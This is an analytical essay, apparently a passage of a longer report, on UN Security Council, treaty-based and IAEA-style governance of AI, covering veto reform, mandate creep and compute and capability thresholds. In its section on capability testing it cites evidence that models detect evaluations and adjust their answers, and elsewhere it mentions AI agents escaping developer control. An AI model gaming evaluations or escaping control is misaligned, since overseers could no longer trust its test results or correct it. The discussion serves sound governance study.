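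A poor country's government may reasonably worry more about having no AI than about losing control of it, and so put capacity first. A forum that represents such governments fairly would be more legitimate, but it would not necessarily produce strict safety rules or better protection.

Neither body may consider military AI. The Assembly handles that on a separate track, under which the Secretary-General has reported on military uses other than lethal autonomous weapons, according to the UN disarmament office's page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*. The division is awkward because an army can buy the same model that a hospital uses. The Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, when governments will review whether it should continue. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* argues that Washington's rejection greatly reduces what the Dialogue can achieve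 in the near term.

### Reforming the Council

Changing the Council's membership or abolishing the veto would require amending the Charter. Under Article 108, two-thirds of UN members must adopt the amendment, and two-thirds, including all five permanent members, must ratify it. Any permanent member can therefore block either change. The Council has grown only once, from 11 members to 15, under an amendment that took effect in 1965.

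Brazil, Germany, India and Japan want permanent seats for themselves and for Africa. The African Union wants at least two permanent seats, with vetoes for as long as the veto exists. Italy, Pakistan and several others want to add only elected seats. All these plans would make the Council more representative, but new vetoes would also give more countries the power to block action on AI. An Indian veto, for example, would give people in the most populous country a much larger say, but it would also let India block any Council action to stop an Indian laboratory.

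The permanent members could agree to limit their use of the veto without amending the Charter. France and Mexico proposed in 2015 that they voluntarily refrain from vetoes in cases of mass atrocity. France suggested that the Secretary-General decide whether a case qualified, at the request of at least 50 states. A similar pledge could cover an AI system that was already causing mass deaths and that nobody could stop, and the scientific panel could assess the facts. The pledge would be hard to apply to a system that was dangerous but had not yet caused mass deaths, because governments would disagree about how dangerous it had to be to qualify. The United States, China and Russia have not accepted the pledge even for atrocities.

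### Dividing the work, as with small arms

The Security Council does not have to write the rules it enforces. Governments divided the work in this way on small arms, such as rifles and pistols. The General Assembly asked for an expert study in 1995. In 2001 it adopted a protocol against illegal gun-making and trafficking, and a UN conference agreed on a programme of action. Governments then negotiated an arms trade treaty. Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the text in March 2013, so its supporters took it to the Assembly, which adopted it within days by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

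The Council meanwhile appointed investigators to find out who was breaking its arms embargoes in particular wars. In 2000 one of its expert panels accused the presidents of Togo and Burkina Faso of helping Angolan rebels evade sanctions. The 2013 treaty connects the two kinds of work by forbidding its members to approve arms transfers that would violate a Council embargo.

For AI, the Assembly could adopt a treaty banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons and requiring governments to report serious incidents. National parliaments could debate the treaty before ratifying it, which would give the rules some of the democratic backing that the Council lacks. The Council would then act against a government that broke the ban or sheltered an AI system nobody could control. Its investigators might trace chips as earlier investigators traced guns. Security Council Report also recommends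 that the Council's work on technology complement other intergovernmental processes and build on the norms agreed there.

This would address the complaint that fifteen governments were legislating for everyone, but it would not make enforcement equal. Russia never signed the arms trade treaty, the United States signed but has not ratified it, and no permanent member has faced a Council arms embargo. The treaty also came eighteen years after the Assembly requested a study, while AI agents become markedly more capable within months.

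## Do limited security mandates stay limited?

Limited security mandates often grow when they have a vague purpose and no end date. The Security Council has imposed permanent duties on every state, frozen people's money without giving them a hearing, and authorized the protection of civilians in a war that ended with the fall of a government. More often, a veto or the threat of one stops the Council from acting. With AI, the Council may well do nothing for years and then pass a sweeping order days after a disaster.

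Mandate creep is the growth of an institution's tasks without new authority. It is hard to identify in the Security Council's case because the Council authorizes most of its own tasks. Marschik (2005), in *The Security Council as World Legislator*, describes how the Council began to run territories, set up war crimes tribunals and draw borders in the 1990s. Until 2001, it took on such tasks only in response to a particular conflict in a particular place.

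### Counter-terrorism duties for every state

The Council adopted resolution 1373 on September 28, 2001, seventeen days after the attacks on New York and Washington. According to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001), the meeting lasted three minutes. Acting under Chapter VII, the Council ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and control their borders effectively. It called on them to report to a new committee within 90 days. It did not define terrorism or say when the duties would end.

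Governments defined terrorism themselves. By 2012 Human Rights Watch had counted more than 140 countries with new counter-terrorism laws. Ethiopia's 2009 law was vague enough for prosecutors to use it against the journalist Eskinder Nega, and a court sentenced him to 18 years in prison. Ethiopia might have jailed him anyway, but the Council had given every government a respectable reason to pass such a law.

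Few states objected at the time. The lawyer Stefan Talmon notes in *A Biztonsági Tanács mint világtörvényhozás* (2005), a Hungarian translation of his article on the Council as world legislature, that none of the 37 states that discussed the resolution in January 2002 complained that the Council was making law for them. Human rights bodies were more worried. The Council told states in 2003 that their counter-terrorism measures must comply with human rights law, and in 2004 it described the kinds of violence it had in mind, but neither step required governments to narrow their definitions of terrorism.

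The duties meanwhile kept growing. In 2017 the Council required states to develop systems for collecting airline passenger records and biometric data, to catch people who travel to join terrorist groups. Musmeci (2023), in *Taking stock*, finds that members welcomed and widely sponsored the newer general resolutions on such fighters. This weakens the expectation that governments will guard against an expanding Council, since a government may welcome an order to watch its own population more closely.

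### A list without a hearing

In 1999 the UN Security Council ordered states to freeze the assets of the Taliban, who then ruled most of Afghanistan and were sheltering Osama bin Laden. It later extended the freeze to a list of people that included bin Laden and his associates, and from January 2002 a person needed no connection with Afghanistan to be listed. A committee of Council members chose the names at governments' request. Those listed had no right to see the evidence against them or answer it.

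Yassin Abdullah Kadi, a Saudi businessman, was put on the UN Security Council's sanctions list in October 2001, and the European Union froze his assets. He challenged the EU regulation, and on September 3, 2008, the European Court of Justice annulled it as far as it applied to him, because he had been unable to defend himself and no court could properly check the case against him. The court reviewed only the European law that carried out the Council's resolution, claimed no power over the resolution itself, and gave the EU three months to correct the fault. The EU listed him again, and European courts ruled for him again in 2010 and 2013.

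*United Nations Security Council, Terrorism and the Rule of Law* cites the judgment together with a January 2010 ruling by the UK Supreme Court, which struck down orders freezing suspects' assets because ministers had gone beyond the powers Parliament gave them. By then the Council had a practical problem, because its list would stop working in Europe if courts there refused to enforce it.

In December 2009 the Council created an independent ombudsperson to examine requests for removal. Since 2011 the ombudsperson's recommendation to remove a name has taken effect after 60 days unless the whole committee agrees to reject it or a member takes the matter to the Council. Dozens of people have come off the list through this procedure, including Kadi in October 2012, eleven years after he was listed.

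The ombudsperson is a real improvement but deals only with the list for Al-Qaida and the Islamic State. People on the Council's other lists still have no independent reviewer of this kind.

### Libya, 2011

By mid-March 2011 Muammar Gaddafi's army was close to the rebel city of Benghazi, and he had promised to show its defenders no mercy. On March 17 the UN Security Council authorized states to take "all necessary measures" to protect civilians. It also imposed a no-fly zone and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Ten members voted in favour, and Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstained.

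Air strikes soon halted the advance on Benghazi, but the campaign lasted seven months. NATO bombed command centres as well as forces near threatened towns, and France supplied weapons to rebels. In April Barack Obama, David Cameron and Nicolas Sarkozy wrote that their mandate was not to remove Gaddafi by force, but also that NATO must keep operating as long as he was in power. Rebels killed him on October 20, after NATO aircraft had hit his convoy. The Council ended the authorization on October 31.

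Russia and China accused NATO of exceeding the mandate, as did South Africa, which had voted for it. The intervening governments answered that no civilian in a rebel town would be safe while Gaddafi ruled. That may have been true, but it shows how little the stated purpose limited them, since almost any military aim can serve to protect somebody. In 2016 a British parliamentary committee concluded that a limited intervention had drifted into a policy of regime change.

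The Council did very little after the Libya intervention to keep later mandates limited. In November 2011 Brazil proposed that the Council monitor how states use an authorization of force, under the name "responsibility while protecting", but the Council never adopted the idea. Russia and China had guarded against a repeat of Libya by vetoing a draft resolution on Syria in October 2011, even though it authorized no force. Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria separately from the Libyan experience.

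### Resolution 1540, the closest model for AI

Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously on April 28, 2004, aims to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state actors. Earlier that year, the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan had admitted selling nuclear technology abroad. Existing treaties dealt mainly with states' actions. The American lawyer Eric Rosand, excerpted in *United Nations* on the student site Get Revising, argues that a new treaty would have taken many years and that the Council was right to fill the gap.

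The resolution gives states three main duties. They must not help non-state actors obtain or use these weapons. They must pass and enforce laws that forbid anyone to make, acquire or use them, or to assist or finance such an attempt. They must also control the materials by accounting for them, guarding them and checking exports. Each state decides how to do this under its own legal system, and the resolution does not change rights or duties under the weapons treaties.

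Talmon considers this legislation in the proper sense. An order to freeze bin Laden's assets concerns particular people, but an order to freeze the assets of anyone who commits terrorist acts is general and abstract. It applies to an unlimited number of cases and usually has no end date. He finds four resolutions up to 2005 that meet this test: 1373, 1540 and two about the International Criminal Court.

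Resolution 1540 was the first of these to provoke objections to the Council making law at all. India complained that the Council was taking on wider powers to legislate for everyone, and Egypt denied that the Council had any such authority. According to the Acronym Institute, some states also asked during the negotiations why the text didn't address disarmament and whether it would legitimize the weapons some countries already had.

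The committee that monitors the resolution has outlasted its original two-year term. The Council first extended it for two more years, as Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540* recounts, and then for longer periods. The current extension lasts until November 2032, and the duties on states have no end date.

Compliance is harder to judge. According to the United Nations, the committee's chair told the Council in 2025 that 185 member states had submitted a first report and 8 had not. Only 48 had submitted national plans. *"Legislative Power" of the United Nations Security Council* (Wang, 2025) cites a 2016 committee report that covers a checklist of 332 possible measures for each member state, or 64,076 in total.

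A state can file a report and do little else. In the excerpts on the student site, Talmon calls it a misconception to equate reporting with compliance. He compares the roughly 20 experts who analysed states' reports under resolution 1373 with the European Commission, which had 24,000 permanent staff and 25 countries to supervise. He concludes that Security Council legislation works only with wide support, and that the Council should legislate only as far as members generally want it to.

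Even routine administration can stall. UNODA's *1540er* (2026) reports that the United States, as Council president, had to deliver the committee's annual briefing in March 2026 because members had not yet appointed the year's committee chairs.

Resolution 1540 has lasted much longer than its committee's first mandate suggested, but its subject has hardly grown. It still concerns the same three kinds of weapon. Its main weakness is patchy enforcement, which threatens people's freedom much less than an undefined war on terrorism does.

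### What Morocco's suggestion might look like

In the September 2025 debate, Morocco suggested a measure like resolution 1540 for AI capacities that reached "terrorist groups and non-state actors", according to the United Nations transcript. *Nasser Bourita Calls for the Responsible Use of AI* (Moho Amer, 2025) presents this as a call for a framework to keep dangerous applications out of the wrong hands. Morocco did not say which capacities it meant.

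Taken literally, the phrase is far too broad. Nearly everyone who uses AI is a non-state actor, including a student writing an essay. Nerve gas has no ordinary use, so an order to keep it from private hands costs the public nothing, but the same order for AI would abolish most of the industry. A narrower text, in plain words, might run as follows:

1. The use of AI by non-state actors to make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons is a threat to the peace. AI in general is not.
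2. No state may help a non-state actor use AI for this purpose.
3. Every state must make it a crime to do so, or knowingly to assist or finance it.
4. Every state must require developers on its territory to take reasonable steps against such use and to report serious attempts. It may choose the method.
5. The resolution gives no authority over political speech, other uses of AI or AI research in general, and it does not authorize force.
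6. A committee with independent scientists will publish a yearly review of how states carry out these duties.
7. The duties and the committee end after three years unless the Council renews them.

The first three points add little to resolution 1540, which already forbids any form of help with such weapons. The fourth adds more and is the most likely to expand. "Reasonable steps" could at first mean filtering questions about pathogens and later mean requiring a licence for every large model. Because each state chooses its own method, the Council does not have to choose between safety and research, but a state could also satisfy the text with a very weak law.

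The draft would not cover a government's own weapons programme. It also would not cover AI agents that escape a developer's control, since nobody has put them in the wrong hands. Members who wanted to cover loss of control would need a separate text with a different prohibition, and should not interpret this one more broadly to include it.

Some states would predictably object. In the same debate, Russia opposed rules that divide AI applications into good and bad, and asked who would decide. Security Council Report records similar resistance in a 2024 debate on cyber threats, where Egypt said the Council "should not be utilized as a legislative body" and Switzerland said developing rules of behaviour was the General Assembly's job. These objections are strongest against point four, which creates a new duty, and weakest against enforcing an existing one.

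A more modest option would build on Resolution 1540, which requires export controls on "related materials". The resolution defines these to include technology on national control lists that could be used to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, so a government can already add a dangerous model or a specialized biological tool to its list. The Council could confirm that reading and ask the existing committee to collect examples. This would require no new committee or crime, but it would do nothing about models that developers had already published.

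### Why mandates grow, and what has helped

The most obvious reason mandates expand is an open-ended aim. "Terrorism" and "protecting civilians" each left room for actions that some Council members had not expected. The usual remedy is to list powers and exclusions. This seems to have partly worked in Libya, where the limits that failed were unwritten ones. The resolution expressly ruled out an occupation force, and none came, although several countries reportedly sent small teams of special forces.

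Emergency measures also tend to become permanent. As Global Issues reports, in September 2026 the Council marked 25 years since the attacks that led to resolution 1373, and the counter-terrorism bodies it set up then still operate. Expiry dates can help prevent this. In 2002 the Council unanimously asked the International Criminal Court to defer for twelve months any cases against peacekeepers from countries that had not joined the court. A year later the Council renewed the request with twelve votes in favor and three abstentions. In 2004 the United States tried to renew it again but gave up for lack of support, and the exemption lapsed.

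But members can renew a mandate out of habit, as the increasingly long extensions of the 1540 committee suggest. An expiry date can also end useful work. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the experts who monitored sanctions on North Korea, and their work ended the following month.

The third cause is that those who use a power also interpret it. NATO governments decided what protecting Libyans required, and the sanctions committee decided whether its own evidence was good enough. Independent review has worked best where the reviewer could block a measure in practice. European judges could not remove a name from the UN list, but they could unfreeze the assets. No court had similar power over an air campaign, and Brazil's milder proposal for monitoring was not adopted.

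The American lawyer David Caron identified a fourth cause in *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council* (1993). A permanent member can use its veto to stop the Council from ending a measure as well as from starting one. The Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in August 1990 to force it out of Kuwait. Iraqi troops had left by the following March, but the Council kept the sanctions, now mainly to make Iraq disarm, and either the United States or Britain could veto their removal. The Council lifted most of them only in May 2003, after those two countries had invaded Iraq.

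Caron suggested writing a different voting rule for termination into the original resolution. The ombudsperson's procedure does something like this on a small scale. Once the ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end unless those who want to keep them act. An AI resolution could similarly end a restriction 60 days after the scientists in point six found that it no longer reduced the danger, unless nine members voted to keep it.

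The Council would also need an ombudsperson if it ever drew up a list of forbidden developers or customers. A company or university laboratory cut off from chips because of secret intelligence would be in much the same position as Kadi.

### Paralysis is commoner

Libya alone gives a very misleading idea of how often the Council goes too far, because vetoes often prevent it from acting. Since 2011 Russia has vetoed more than fifteen draft resolutions on Syria, where the UN estimates that the war killed over 300,000 civilians in its first ten years. The United States vetoed six drafts demanding a ceasefire in Gaza between October 2023 and September 2025.

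Wang finds that the Council has largely refrained from legislating in the past decade, partly because of the criticism of resolution 1540, and thinks changes in international politics have made further expansion of its legislative powers impossible. "Impossible" seems too strong, since the Council made rules on passenger data in 2017. But recent attempts to deal with new weapons support the general point. In April 2024 Russia vetoed an American and Japanese draft that urged states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, although a 1967 treaty already bans placing them there. A rival Russian text failed the next month, with seven votes on each side.

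If members cannot reaffirm a ban that is more than fifty years old, they are unlikely to agree soon on a new one for AI. They also could not keep the word "anticipate" in their 2024 statement on science. For now, paralysis is the more likely failure, and the worse one if a catastrophe is close.

The speed of AI development makes both paralysis and mandate creep more likely. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* observes that AI evolves faster than diplomatic consensus can form. A text that took three years to negotiate might describe models no longer in use. Negotiators who feared this would be tempted to use a phrase like "advanced AI and related technologies", which is broad enough to stay current but also broad enough to let the mandate expand.

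Defining the forbidden result is safer than defining the technology. The first three points of the draft would stay relevant because a plague weapon would still fit its definition after today's models are obsolete. Point four would become outdated, which is the main reason for the three-year limit. If a veto blocked renewal, the national laws that states had already passed would normally stay in force, so less would be lost than when the North Korea experts stopped work.

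The mandate would be much more likely to expand after a disaster. Members who had refused for years to discuss a definition might then adopt one overnight, or act without one, as they did on terrorism in 2001. Governments that want the Council's role to stay small therefore have a reason to negotiate a narrow text now, even if they expect a veto. A draft with exclusions and an end date would then at least be available when someone proposed rushing a resolution through.

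## Could a technical agency modelled on the IAEA stay neutral about values?

A technical agency could be impartial between countries, but its work would still require value judgments. Any test of whether an AI system is dangerous needs a cut-off, and whoever chooses it has to weigh false alarms against missed dangers. A political body could make that choice openly and leave the agency to apply the cut-off to everyone in the same way.

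Even a narrow Security Council mandate on AI would need someone to establish the facts. Most proposals for a body to do this model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Habermas describes as an executive organ of the Council.

### How the IAEA works

Under its statute, which took effect in 1957, the IAEA promotes the peaceful use of atomic energy and checks that nobody uses its help for military purposes. Its staff may not take instructions from any government, and they must keep the industrial secrets they learn. But they work under a Director General who answers to a Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit.

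NTI's *International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) Board of Governors* (2024) lists 13 designated members, which the outgoing Board chooses from the states with the most advanced nuclear technology, overall or in their region. The agency's full membership elects the other 22. Each Board member has one vote, none has a veto, and a simple majority decides most questions.

Inspectors' access depends on which agreements a state has signed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires members without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nobody is using nuclear material for forbidden purposes. The state declares what material it has and where, and inspectors check the records, take measurements and install seals and cameras.

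A state's declaration of its nuclear material can be accurate but incomplete. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret nuclear weapons programme, some of it at a site they regularly visited. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places, but states may decline to sign it. UNIDIR (2020), the UN's disarmament research institute, explains that the agency can conclude that *all* of a state's nuclear material is in peaceful use only if the state has both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. Even then, the IAEA acknowledges in its glossary of safeguards terms that absolute assurance is impossible.

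The rules are also unequal. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognizes let the agency inspect only the facilities they choose to list. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items, as Nuclear Engineering International notes.

Inspectors plan their visits around a fixed amount of material called a significant quantity, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. They cannot rule out that somebody could make a nuclear explosive from roughly that much. They try to visit often enough that a state could not divert that much between inspections.

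People chose these figures, although they look like plain physics. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium because it makes different assumptions about the adversary. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center has published an argument for cutting the figures for weapons-usable material by a factor of about eight. If the IAEA, which Moore describes as chronically underfunded, halved its plutonium figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often. He therefore calls any change politically charged.

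When inspectors find a violation, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. Under the statute, if the Board agrees that the state has broken its agreement, it "shall" report this to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case* describes the process as clear and automatic in theory.

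In practice the Board has used its discretion. VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, counted only six cases of non-compliance up to 2022. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched uranium. The Board expressed serious concern but made no finding of non-compliance, largely because the amounts were tiny and the government was cooperating. Those are sensible reasons, but they depend on judgement as well as on inspectors' measurements.

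### The Iran file

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities. Inspectors then established that Iran had concealed enrichment work for about 18 years. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 but, as MyJoyOnline recounts, did not refer it to the Security Council until February 2006. Russia and China voted for the referral. The Council ordered Iran to stop some of its nuclear work, imposed sanctions when it refused, and suspended them under the 2015 nuclear deal.

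Inspectors later found traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared, and Iran did not explain them to the agency's satisfaction. In June 2024 the Board censured Iran by 20 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Russia and China cast the two votes against, according to The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran*.

On June 12, 2025, the Board again found Iran in non-compliance. According to the UK government (2025), the resolution also found that the agency's inability to confirm the programme was peaceful raised questions for the Security Council. But the Board did not yet refer the case there. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed nuclear sites later that month. Within a week of the first attack, Director General Rafael Grossi said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

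Iran suspended cooperation after the strikes and kept inspectors away from the bombed sites. The old sanctions returned later in 2025. In June 2026 the Board demanded access and an account of Iran's near weapons-grade uranium but again made no referral, according to Ynetnews' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

On September 1, 2026, the agency reported that it "could not verify the status" of the sites or the material in them. On September 9, the Board voted 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the resolution, and Russia, China and Niger opposed it (Al-Monitor, 2026).

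Nobody seriously disputes the finding of September 1, and Iran does not claim that inspectors have seen the bombed sites. The disagreement is over who is to blame for the inspection gap and what should follow from it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, as saying that the strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November he argued that blaming Iran reversed cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from Press TV, the Iranian state broadcaster.

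Russia, China and Iran complained in a joint statement that the referral "risks politicizing" a technical matter. They have a point, since one of the resolution's sponsors had bombed the sites that inspectors could not visit. But Russia's and China's own votes are also hard to explain on technical grounds. They supported a referral in 2006, when inspectors could still visit Iran's declared plants, and opposed one in 2026, when inspectors could not enter the most important ones.

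So the IAEA's technical work has kept its credibility better than its Board has. No Board member can veto a referral to the Security Council, but two opponents of this referral have vetoes there, so the Council is unlikely to act.

### Proposals for an AI agency

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need something like an IAEA for superintelligence. Any project above a threshold of capability or computing power, which they did not specify, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict how they released their models. They wanted the agency to concentrate on existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to individual countries, which is close to Habermas's division of labour.

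Academic surveys that year considered a wider range of bodies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarizes four that Lewis Ho and colleagues described: one to assess the science, one to set and monitor standards, one to spread access to AI and one to do safety research. Only the standards body resembles the IAEA's inspectorate. Robert Trager and colleagues proposed that an international organization certify countries instead of companies. It would check whether each government supervised its developers properly, and other states would refuse to import goods made with AI from countries that failed. Enforcement would depend on trade and would not require an order from the Security Council.

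Proposals from 2025 are more specific about what to measure. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonize national rules requiring developers to give notice of training runs above roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its auditors might eventually test models inside data centres. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes adapting the IAEA's full range of methods, from cameras to satellite images, so that governments could detect and stop forbidden training. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes a plan by Robinson for a UN-convened agency by 2028. The plan would begin with talks between the United States and China.

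*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log how many hours its chips spend on every task. Auditors could then see what share goes into making models more capable, and a slowdown agreement could limit that share. Dean and Larsen think the error would be about 6% with extra checks, even if companies tried to cheat. An international agency could use this method, though they propose it for companies that have agreed to slow down.

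Companies also have secrets to protect. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the work of outside evaluators with unusually good access. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative because it might help competitors. The IAEA keeps industrial secrets too, but an AI agency that withheld most of its evidence would be asking governments to accept conclusions they couldn't check. The Chinese government would have little reason to accept a summary of secret evidence about an American laboratory.

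### Computing power as a substitute for plutonium

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) argues that the IAEA model does not work for AI because nuclear inspectors deal with physical things. They can count centrifuges and detect traces of uranium. AI capability has no such substance, and *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) adds that it has no proper unit either. Unlike a kilogram, which is always the same amount, one more point on a benchmark may be a tiny improvement or a large one.

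The nearest thing to a physical quantity is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. For a standard model, a common rule of thumb is

*compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens*,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 16 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> = 9.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

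That model would fall just below the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> in California's law on frontier AI, but well above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Either threshold has advantages for a neutral agency. A developer can calculate the total computation before training begins, and large runs need chips and electricity that are hard to hide. Inspectors also don't have to judge what a model ought to say.

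But compute is an increasingly poor guide to danger. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the models it released that year, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on a 10<sup>26</sup> threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup>, which McCandlish expects would affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors.

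A lower threshold would help only for a while. Suppose that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would take about 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, and in three years it would fall below the new threshold too. The agency would have to keep lowering the threshold, catching more harmless models each time. A threshold for plutonium is much easier to maintain, because 8 kg of it will be no more dangerous in 2050 than it is now. Developers could also split a training run among several providers, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares to money launderers splitting deposits.

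In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a different measure, pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Laboratories would agree on limits and cross each one only when they could better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn skills such as solving problems and writing code.

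Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Three successive Claude models had almost the same loss, yet scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which might make models less safe. He would rather combine several tests of what finished models can do.

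### Testing for dangerous abilities

A capability test at least measures what people are worried about. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes a biological weapons test that compares how novices perform with and without an AI model, much as Hong and colleagues did in their trial. The developer decides beforehand what level of ability would be intolerable.

Such tests can show that a model has an ability, but Rost points out that they cannot prove it lacks one, because the testers may have prompted it badly. He also cites evidence that models can tell when they are being evaluated, with up to 80% accuracy, and adjust their answers. An agency that found no such ability could honestly report only that its tests had not detected one.

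The agency would still have to make decisions based on evidence this uncertain. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner would demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of such a mistake *inductive risk*.

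In a hypothetical example, developers submit 1,000 AI models to an agency over several years, and 50 of them could actually help a novice make a biological weapon. The agency gives each model the same test and blocks the release of any that scores at or above a cut-off.

| | Cut-off at 60 points | Cut-off at 80 points |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models blocked | 45 | 30 |
| Dangerous models missed | 5 | 20 |
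| Harmless models blocked | 190 | 19 |
| Total mistakes | 195 | 39 |

If all mistakes counted equally, a cut-off of 80 would be far better. But a cut-off of 60 catches 15 more dangerous models and blocks 171 more harmless ones, which is 11.4 false alarms for each extra catch. Someone who thinks missing a dangerous model is 20 times as bad as blocking a harmless one should therefore choose 60, and someone who thinks it is only 5 times as bad should choose 80, even if they agree on every number in the table. A better test would reduce both kinds of mistake, but unless it were perfect, somebody would still have to choose how to trade one against the other.

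In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) make such a choice openly. When defining which uses of computing power count as making AI more capable, they would rather include some harmless work than leave out work that speeds up progress. That preference is reasonable for people who fear rapid progress, but a government that fears falling behind might choose the opposite.

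### Can scientists leave the choice to others?

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let others decide what to do. An AI agency could likewise report a 30% chance that a model would help a novice build a weapon, without calling the model dangerous or safe.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) works in roughly this way. It reviews published research but does not carry out inspections or prescribe policy. It uses terms with fixed meanings, such as "very likely" for a probability of at least 90%. Even so, governments approve the summaries line by line, and in 2014 they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. The underlying chapters kept the analysis, which offers some protection against political editing.

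Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. To report a probability of 30%, a scientist has to accept that the evidence supports that figure, and she could be wrong about this too. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), the philosopher Heather Douglas adds that scientists make such judgments throughout a study, not only when they draw its conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Pathologists looked at the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about which showed malignant tumours. A pathologist who counts doubtful cases as cancer will make dioxins look more dangerous than one who doesn't.

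An AI evaluator faces the same problem when a model gives a half-correct answer about growing a virus. Counting it as a success raises the model's score, perhaps past the cut-off. Politicians will never review most of these decisions.

### Impartial without being value-free

The best reply to Rudner and Douglas is that neutrality can mean either making no value judgments or applying them impartially. A police officer who enforces a speed limit applies someone else's judgment about how to weigh drivers' time against pedestrians' lives, and she is impartial if she stops her friends as readily as strangers. An AI agency could be neutral in this second sense if a political body set the cut-off in public and explained which mistakes it most wanted to avoid, and the agency used the same test on every developer.

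Douglas's point means that the agency would also need rules for doubtful cases. The political body could decide in advance how evaluators should mark half-correct answers. The evaluators could grade answers without knowing whose model produced them, and publish their disagreements. These measures would make it difficult for anyone to secretly favour one country, though they wouldn't remove values from the work.

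The political body that set the cut-off would be deciding how much risk is acceptable, and it would face the same dilemma over vetoes as the Security Council. If it copied the IAEA's Board, the United States and China would have assured seats but no veto, and might refuse to join. If they had vetoes, they could weaken the cut-off until it applied to nobody.

Iran's case suggests that an agency should keep its technical findings separate from the decision to refer a case. The Board took five months after its 2005 finding to send the case to the Council, and almost fifteen after its 2025 finding, so both sides had time to treat the referral as a bargaining tool. An AI agency could instead refer a case automatically when a result crossed a cut-off announced in advance. But the agency would then lose the discretion that spared South Korea a referral, and governments might be less willing to admit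 mistakes.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has a rule of this kind. Any member can demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory, and the executive council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The OPCW also treats its members more equally than the IAEA does, since the chemical weapons ban allows no member to keep the weapons, and the United States and Russia both had to declare and destroy their stocks. But in the ban's first quarter-century no member demanded an inspection of another, perhaps because each feared a demand in return.

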